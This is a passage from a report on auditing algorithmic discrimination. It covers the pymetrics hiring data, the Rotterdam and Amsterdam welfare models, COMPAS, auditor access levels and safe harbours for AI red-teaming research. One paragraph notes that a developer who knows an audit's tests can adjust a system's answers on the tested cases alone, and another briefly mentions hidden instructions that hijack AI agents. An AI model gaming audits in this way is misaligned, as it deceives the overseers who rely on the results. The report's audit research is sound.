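A paired advert shows what happened to real people after the platform's predictions, the advertiser's budget and rivals' bids had all taken effect, whereas a laboratory prompt shows how a model responds to an invented case. An experiment on the prediction model alone could not have revealed that Meta's remedy made adverts more expensive, because the added cost arises in the auction. Testing products also lets auditors compare results from before and after a company says it has fixed a problem.

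When a test covers the whole system, the effects of its parts are hard to separate. Ali and colleagues could vary an advert's budget and content because advertisers control both, but they could not switch off the platform's relevance predictions or change what competitors bid. Similarly, buyers of face analysis can establish that a product fails on darker-skinned women, but they need the developer's data or a new version to test to learn whether more varied training photographs would help.

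These audits exclude some people before measurement starts. An audience built from voter records omits anyone who is not registered, and Meta can only show adverts to people whose details match an account. The lists in the Meta study were half Black and half white, but the estimated target audience was split 42% to 58%, a difference that Imana and colleagues attribute to unequal rates of matching. Their figures therefore cover only the people Meta could match to accounts. Raji and Buolamwini similarly left out photographs in which the software detected no face, so a product that failed to detect darker faces would not have scored worse for it.

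An auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. The Meta study compared only Black and white people, the two largest racial groups in its voter data. NIST often has to use country of birth in place of ethnicity, so it avoids countries with a lot of recent immigration, such as the United States and the UK. The police test included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, too few for separate results. None of these tests covers disability, because neither voter files nor passport-style photographs reliably record it.

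## Audits that had the model or its decision records

An organisation that uses a model to make decisions about people usually stores the data it had on each person, the score and the decision. An auditor with those records does not have to invent applicants or guess the organisation's cut-off. If the stored model still runs, the auditor can also check what its output would have been in other cases. Outsiders have rarely obtained the records or the model, but researchers and journalists have obtained one or both from a hiring vendor and two Dutch cities.

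### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, scored all the applications. It gave the researchers the data and had no veto over their findings.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics built to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications, so employers are unlikely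 to look at applicants who aren't recommended, and Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat them as rejected.

Across all positions, the results pass the four-fifths rule. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

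| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Almost a third of Black applicants (30.70%) applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black applicants. If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

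Adverse impact by sex alone was much rarer, affecting women in only 17 positions and men in one. The figures rise again for combinations of race and sex, with 43.84% of Black women's applications going to positions that had adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase may be due to chance, which tends to lower impact ratios when the groups are smaller and more numerous.

### How pooling hides a disparity

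Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, a model recommends 80 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants. For the second, it recommends 40 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants. Over both jobs it recommends 120 of 200 people from each group, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. Within each job the ratio is 0.5, for Black applicants in the first and for white applicants in the second. A Black applicant whom the model rejected for the first job gains nothing from its preference for other Black applicants in the second.

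Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives a similar example, in which the tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the pymetrics data, though, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the disparity was mostly diluted rather than canceled out. In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, their selection rate was about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, so the shortfall shrinks to about 7 points when spread over all their applications.

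Even modest pooling hid adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupational groups, the impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering. But after correction for multiple tests, 16.7% of individual computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

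Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose one model recommends 80% of applicants for the first job and another recommends 40% for the second. If 150 white and 50 Black people apply for the first job, and 50 white and 150 Black people apply for the second, the pooled rates are 70% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.71, although each model recommended both groups at the same rate.

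US guidelines assess selection job by job because they are meant to identify discrimination by an employer. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an auditor of a vendor should also assess each job separately. Official guidance on New York City's audit law does not distinguish between jobs in this way.

### Chance findings and missing answers

At the 5% level, 772 tests of fair models would produce a few dozen false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings, in this case to 5%, instead of the probability of even one. It works as follows:

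1. The auditor calculates a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model selected both groups at the same rate.
2. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. The auditor compares the smallest with 5% × 1/772, the second with 5% × 2/772, and so on down the list.
4. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and counts that result and all those above it as significant.

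Under this correction, the hundredth result on the list needs a p-value of about 0.65% or less, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.0065% or less for every result. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82. It does not remove the exaggeration caused by comparing each group with the one that had the highest rate in that position.

A researcher estimating how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients needs the corrected figure. The uncorrected figure is more useful to an employer with one position, because that employer has only one test for each group. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

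Missing data is a more serious problem. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their counts to be too low because some affected applicants and positions are missing. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be wrong in either direction if, within one group, people who play the games well are more or less willing to state their race than those who play badly.

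Much of the gap may exist because some employers did not let pymetrics ask for demographic information, rather than because applicants declined to give it. The company has reported that over 75% of players complete its demographic survey. If employers account for most of the missing answers, whole positions are absent from the analysis, and the ratios for the remaining positions are more trustworthy.

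Title VII, whose standard the study applies, also did not cover some of the jobs. Only 55% of the employers were clients in North America, and London was the most common city among applicants. The study's figures are therefore estimates of how often selection rates diverged by the American standard, and some of those divergences could not have violated Title VII.

### An earlier audit with a milder result

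In 2020, pymetrics paid for an outside audit of its system. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues concluded in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the company had passed. They examined the source code and seven completed notebooks, the working files in which pymetrics staff build a model for a client. Most of the work concerned the one notebook that came with its data.

The auditors tested pymetrics' claim that every model satisfies the four-fifths rule before it goes into use. Pymetrics checks each new model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial and ethnic group. The model has to pass at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. The auditors confirmed that the code performed this test correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed in manipulated data about current employees, as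 a client who wanted a biased model might do, but could not get a biased model past the checks.

Wilson and colleagues found that nothing in the software stopped a member of staff from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. The safeguards were manual, consisting of a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and they considered these reasonable protection.

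Their result is compatible with the later one because the two studies tested different things. A model can recommend similar shares of each demographic group in a balanced reference group but quite different shares among the people who apply for a particular job. Black applicants for a software job, for instance, may differ from Black players in the reference group, and white applicants from white players, in ways that affect their scores. Wilson and colleagues were concerned about this because they could not establish whether the reference group resembled real applicants. They considered the company's later checks on actual applicants a reasonable remedy, but those checks were outside the agreed scope of the audit.

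Pymetrics says it withdraws and replaces a model in use if these checks find that it has become unfair. The later study shows that adverse impact affected tens of thousands of applications despite this policy. It does not report how quickly pymetrics noticed the adverse impact in any of the 82 positions or whether it replaced their models. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US law, but it reported averages instead of results for each position.

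### Running stored models on people who never applied

Decision records show only the decisions a model actually made. Most people in the pymetrics data applied for one position, so the data didn't show how the other models would have scored them. But because the games were largely the same for every job and the models were deterministic, Bommasani and colleagues could ask what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere.

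They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score each of them with 495 models. The company had developed those models over several years and had changed its infrastructure since, so the run produced outcomes for only 939 people. A model whose parameters stay the same can thus become partly untestable, because it also needs software that prepares its inputs in the original way. Scoring the 939 people with all 495 models yielded 464,805 decisions, although their real applications had involved an average of only 1.23 models each.

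The researchers also used the re-run to study people who are rejected everywhere they apply. In the real records, 10% of those who applied for four positions received no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% received none, which is only about 20 people.

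In the re-run, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also looked at a narrower set for each person, consisting of models that had scored at least one of the same applicants as a model the person had applied to. These sets averaged 145 models. Applicants would have needed to try 25 models from their set to reduce the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

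One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance affects every application in that period. Some people may also lack qualities that most of the employers want. The researchers found no comparable excess of repeated rejections in the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large companies. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so they could hardly have revealed lasting differences between people.

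Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of applicants who get none, and that an employer whose first choice takes another job will hire the runner-up. They are discussing final hiring, and say little about how often a person must apply before a human reads the application. They accept that a shared algorithm can change who is excluded, and could possibly exclude a whole social group if it is extremely biased. They also see an advantage for auditors, because discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they result from many.

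A re-run is useful for a discrimination audit mainly because it holds the applicants constant. If one model recommends Black and white members of the same sample equally and another does not, the difference comes from the models, not from who applied. Bommasani and colleagues did not use the re-run this way, and their sample was too small for it. People who reported being Black make up 3.6% of all applicants, so a sample of 939 would include about 34 of them. The standard error of their selection rate under any one model would be more than 8 percentage points. A sample with several hundred people from each group would make the comparison feasible.

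### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, received the model file and the code. The city refused to hand over the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of a web page of charts. The journalists could therefore run the model on the data of the about 12,700 people used to train it.

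The model combined 315 facts about a person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments, into a risk score. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The journalists treated the top tenth of scores in the training data as high-risk and ran two tests. In the first, they compared the actual groups, such as men and women. The second was a paired test on thousands of real profiles, in which they made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one and a woman in the other, and left everything else unchanged.

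The two tests often gave different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the excess came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Other characteristics partly offset the model's penalty for being a woman, so comparing the actual groups alone would have understated it.

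Language had a larger effect. When the journalists listed everyone as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they listed the same people as speaking good Dutch. Since poor Dutch often indicates a migrant background, this may amount to indirect discrimination by origin. Combining several traits widened the gap further, with a migrant mother's profile more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

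The journalists did not receive the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% of a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, yet age was the most important input. Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as people over 60 with young children. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

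Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had written code to test for disparities but never used it on the model. The city paused the system in 2021, well before the journalists published. According to an article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, government-backed auditors had by then warned that some of the data could bias the results and that people could not find out whether the model had flagged them.

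### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to identify new welfare applications that needed investigation. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and measured the bias of its caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

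The city's test was whether the model wrongly flagged the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the results through three stages:

| Stage | Groups the model wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| First version, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | People without Dutch nationality (30% more often) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
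| Corrected version, on the same applications | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Corrected version, on live applications from June to August 2023 | People with Dutch nationality, and women (22% more often than men) |

To correct the first version, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had warranted investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. For cases that had not warranted it, the city did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among migrants and suspicious applications.

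The correction worked on the data the city used to check it, but in live use the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Nobody has established why. The cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not obviously why it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, and investigators' judgments of what warranted investigation were partly subjective. Three months of applications also included a limited number of people from each group, so chance may account for some of the reversal.

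The model also failed at its main task, because it led to more investigations and hardly improved the share that found a problem. The city abandoned it in November 2023, though the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date. Before the pilot, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. But the model replaced them entirely during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions from the same months for comparison.

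Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of the new figures differed from those in its own bias report. The overall findings held, but an outside auditor who relied on a single figure might have reported one that the city could not reproduce.

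### Two verdicts from the same records

The choice of measure also affected the verdict in Amsterdam. These are four results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
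| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The third measure is the false positive rate, the share of applicants with nothing wrong who are flagged. The fourth is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016, as Lighthouse Reports summarises, the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, while wrong low-risk labels were almost twice as common for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups because about the same share of Black and white defendants with a given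 score went on to reoffend, a property statisticians call equal calibration. Both sides used the same records, and both calculations were broadly right.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 30 people reoffend. The software labels each person high-risk or low-risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
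| Labelled low-risk | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled low-risk | 5 (10%) | 15 (50%) |

The labels are equally calibrated, because a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups and a low-risk label means 20%. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B. This is because group A has more people who reoffend, so the software labels more of its members high-risk, and 40% of the people with that label in either group will not reoffend.

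The relationship holds generally. If r is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and s the share of its reoffenders whom the software labels high-risk, then:

- false positive rate = r ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − v) ÷ v × s

For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 60%. If v and s are the same for two groups but r differs, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the software makes no false positives. The Amsterdam figures fit this pattern. They imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

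Reducing bias by one definition can increase it by another. In Amsterdam, the correction narrowed the gap in false positive rates between nationalities but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports says such a trade-off always occurs, but only equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

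Amsterdam chose its measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. An investigator deciding how much to trust a flag would have reason to choose the false discovery rate. Auditors who pick the measure after seeing the results can often reach the verdict they want, so it is better to name the measure beforehand and publish the counts readers need to calculate the others.

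The rates of reoffending or fraud in such records may also be inaccurate, because investigators find violations only where they look. If they have searched one group more thoroughly, its recorded rate will be higher, and a model can appear well calibrated because it reproduces the pattern of past searches.

### Cause, qualification and people outside the records

With decision records, auditors can count the people affected, which they cannot do in experiments with invented résumés. The pymetrics records contain the actual mix of applicants for each job and their scores, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how many more applications would have gone forward without the disparity. Amsterdam's live results also showed a reversal that had not appeared in tests on earlier applications.

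Finding the cause is harder. The Rotterdam journalists could isolate the effect of sex because it was one of the model's inputs. The pymetrics models receive only gameplay, and an auditor can't turn a Black applicant's gameplay into a white applicant's by changing one field. A low impact ratio for a position might result from the games, the employees the employer chose as examples, or differences between the applicants. An auditor could isolate the effect of the chosen employees by retraining the model on others, but this requires the vendor's training data and tools.

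The pymetrics data also contains no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so Bommasani and colleagues cannot say whether the models predict performance, whether the rejected applicants were suitable, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. The answers determine whether a disparity is lawful. Employers' performance records would help only in part, because they cover only the people hired. The researchers also do not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations, so they cannot tell how much the final hires reflected the disparities.

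The researchers removed applications without a score, so the data excludes anyone who gave up before receiving one, including people who may have struggled with the games because of a disability. It also excludes people who never saw the advert, or who saw that the employer used such games and did not apply. If a screening method discourages most members of a group and the few who persist do well, the group's impact ratio can look excellent.

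## What auditors are allowed to see and do

Few outside auditors get access to the model itself or to a large set of its decision records. Most can only send inputs to a product and look at the outputs, and some can't do even that without breaking the provider's terms. What they can learn about discrimination therefore depends on what the audited organisation discloses and what its contracts and the law allow.

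### Levels of access

The table lists five kinds of access to a hiring model. Auditors need the access in each row to answer that row's question, because the access in the rows above isn't enough.

| What the auditor gets | A question this access can answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does a woman's name change the decision on an otherwise identical application? |
| Scores or probabilities | Would the gap between men and women grow if the employer raised its cut-off? |
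| Parameters | Does the model pick up applicants' race from other details and store it internally? |
| Training data and documents | Does the gap come from the outcome that the developers chose to predict? |
| Live decision logs | What share of the real applicants in each group did the employer reject? |

An auditor who sees only a model's decisions can't detect a penalty that doesn't move any test applicant across the cut-off. If the model takes three points off applications with a woman's name, but all the test applicants score at least ten points above the cut-off, the decisions will be the same for men's and women's names. An auditor who also sees the scores can detect the penalty and work out what would happen at other cut-offs.

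Parameters show how the model arrives at a score. In a simple formula, they are the points each fact adds to the score. A neural network has too many to read this way, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess a fact about a person from the network's internal values. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' political views. If no probe can tell conservatives from liberals, that is good evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to a user's politics. An auditor could look for traces of race in the same way. Finding them would prove less than finding none, because a network can hold information that has no effect on its decisions.

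Training data and documents show what the developers did and why. If they show, for instance, that the people whose judgments trained a model all came from one social group, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Decision logs show what happened to real applicants after the employer set a cut-off and staff reviewed the results.

An auditor may have the access listed in a lower row of the table without having the access listed in the rows above it. The Rotterdam journalists, for example, had the model and its training data but not the results of investigations.

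Casper and colleagues call a limited view of a model's internals, such as probabilities, "grey-box" access, full access to its parameters "white-box" access, and access to data, code and documents "outside-the-box" access. They want every audit to state which kinds of access the auditor had, since readers can't interpret the result without knowing.

### Whether querying the model is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers on the tested cases alone. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters around it, and learns little about how to fix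 a problem. Companies have an interest in keeping access narrow. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to the development process, partly because auditors can't design a separate procedure for every company's process. In a later version, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), they explain that the trained model matters most because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor can't predict the product's behavior from either. Querying the model shows how it behaves and exposes fewer trade secrets. The same test can also be used on several vendors' products and reused after a redesign.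 They doubt that auditors need more than queries and a realistic set of applicants if they are only comparing selection rates.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum and accept that it can't reveal developers' intentions or give a rejected applicant the reasons for a decision. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the different kinds of failure the two papers consider. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples are rare inputs that make a model do something dangerous, and these are much easier to find with access to the parameters. A gap in selection rates, by contrast, is an average over many applicants, so auditors can measure it well with ordinary sampling.

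A hypothetical hiring score shows what each side gets right. An employer using it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.7. The vendor says only that the score predicts "success", but it actually predicts whether someone will stay for two years. Women used to leave sooner because of a shift pattern the employer has since dropped.

An auditor with a realistic set of applicants and the employer's cut-off can query the model to measure the gap between the pass rates of men and women. Changing an applicant's sex has no effect, because the model doesn't receive it. The auditor then varies other details and finds that a career break lowers the score by eight points. More women than men have had one. But a career break might predict poor work or only an early departure, and the auditor can't tell which from the scores.

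The parameters would confirm the eight points but not show what the developers trained the model to predict. The auditor needs their specification to learn that, and the training records to test how the choice of target affects the results. She could use records of the same past employees to train 20 models to predict two-year stays and 20 to predict sales. She has to train several of each because a single pair might differ by chance. If the models predicting stays had impact ratios between 0.66 and 0.74, and those predicting sales had ratios between 0.88 and 0.93, the choice of target would explain most of the gap.

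Casper and colleagues are right, in this case, that queries can't explain the disparity or show whether it is justified. But the auditor needed data and documents, not the model's parameters. This supports Cen and Alur's suggestion of combining queries with a few carefully chosen kinds of additional access. The question also arises with pymetrics, whose models learn to recognise people who resemble an employer's current staff.

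In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) lists what to ask for, including the objective function (the formula that defines the goal of training), the variables behind each decision, the sources of the data and the outcome rates for each protected group. If developers can't supply a document, they have to justify its absence. She also asks whether the organisation keeps a sample of its training data for later audits, which the retraining experiment would require. She wrote the checklist for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, but it is not the Board's official position.

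Companies object that such access could leak their models or data. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. An auditor can work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. An auditor can also develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the company run them on the real ones. In the hiring example, the auditor's retraining code could run on the vendor's servers and return only the impact ratios.

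Whether a company gives auditors access may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes a model to be fair until an auditor shows otherwise, the company has no incentive to disclose anything. If the company had to prove the model was fair, it would need to produce the evidence.

### Contracts, costs and computer-misuse law

An uninvited auditor must follow the provider's terms of service or risk the consequences. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited outside testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension also stops a researcher's other work on the same model, so some researchers choose safer topics or share their findings with only a few people.

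Paired tests of general-purpose language models have this problem less often, because asking a model to assess a résumé is ordinary use. Testing a hiring product is harder because an outsider usually has to become a customer or pose as an applicant, and websites commonly forbid false identities.

Posing as applicants is also slow. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% takes 770 applicants, and if each had to spend half an hour on assessment games, the test would take 385 hours. Limits on the number of queries can also rule out large tests. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap may be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. A cap of 1,000 would allow the 770-applicant test, but not a test for a gap between 50% and 45%, which takes more than 3,000 queries.

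Trade secrecy restricts access even when the law requires an assessment. California's privacy act, for example, requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but lets them withhold trade secrets. Invited auditors may see more than outsiders, but non-disclosure terms often limit what they can publish.

For years, US researchers also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles sued the government over the Act. They included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later worked on the 2021 audit of pymetrics. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act, and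 dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It added that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges. This helps discrimination testers, but the department can change its policy, and a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Neither the policy nor such a ruling prevents a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

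### Protection for good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such tests. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide whom to trust, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

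In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some companies protected security research, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* noted that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

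In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. HackerOne's announcement named well-known customers but did not say which had adopted the new terms. The protection covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so an employer's promise might not protect someone who tests a vendor's model. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer said one reason for the framework was that the Justice Department's policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

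The large developers still run their own programmes, but these offer less to an auditor looking for discrimination than to someone looking for a security hole. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers and commissions their work, and that some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks to coordinate the timing. In March 2026 OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of safety problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Discrimination is not on the list of problems covered. OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm if they have a specific fix, but a three-point gap in selection rates seldom has one.

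### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Europe has gone further by making some access compulsory. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, can also request internal data. Both groups must use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination.

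Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to order access. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge.

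The European Commission began by enforcing researchers' access to public data under the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too difficult for researchers to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including barriers to researchers' access. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

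The scope of Article 40 seriously limits its use for discrimination audits. It might help a researcher study how LinkedIn distributes job adverts, but it doesn't cover the software employers use to screen applicants, or the systems used by lenders, insurers and welfare agencies. Article 40 also gives researchers access to data but no right to run a platform's model on invented people. According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but sets no minimum conditions for outside researchers' access, and the UK and the US had only non-binding proposals. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider a requirement like Article 40 for hiring algorithms.

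### What pymetrics agreed to

Without such a law, researchers have to negotiate. The pymetrics study rested on a contract between a university and the company, which the researchers published with their results. Its main terms were:

- **Purpose:** the researchers could use the data only for the agreed project, which covered repeated rejection and comparisons between groups.
- **Publication:** pymetrics could review a paper for 30 days and remove its confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. It could delay publication for another 30 days to apply for a patent.
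- **Negative findings:** the company could start to fix a problem before publication and have the paper record its efforts.
- **Sharing:** the researchers could not pass the data to anyone else without consent.
- **End:** access ran until 31 December 2025, and the university had to delete the data within 24 hours of the end of the term. Either side could cancel earlier with 30 days' notice.

Under the contract, only written material that the company had marked confidential counted as confidential, and the company had to allow enough detail about the data for a complete and accurate publication. These terms made it hard for the company to suppress an unwelcome result by calling it confidential. The company's right to cancel was a greater threat to the researchers' independence, because the company could have ended the project once it saw what the analysis was likely to show.

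The ban on sharing the data and the duty to delete it protected applicants' privacy, but they also prevent other researchers from checking the calculations on the original data or extending them to later years unless pymetrics' owner agrees. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. This kind of agreement requires a company willing to be embarrassed, and such companies may not be typical.

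### Finding out who belongs to which group

Even complete decision logs don't reveal a disparity if nobody recorded the applicants' race or disability. The pymetrics data, for instance, lacked the sex of 52% of applicants and the race of most. An employer that doesn't collect this information has less data to protect and less evidence that could be used against it.

Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses. A common method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

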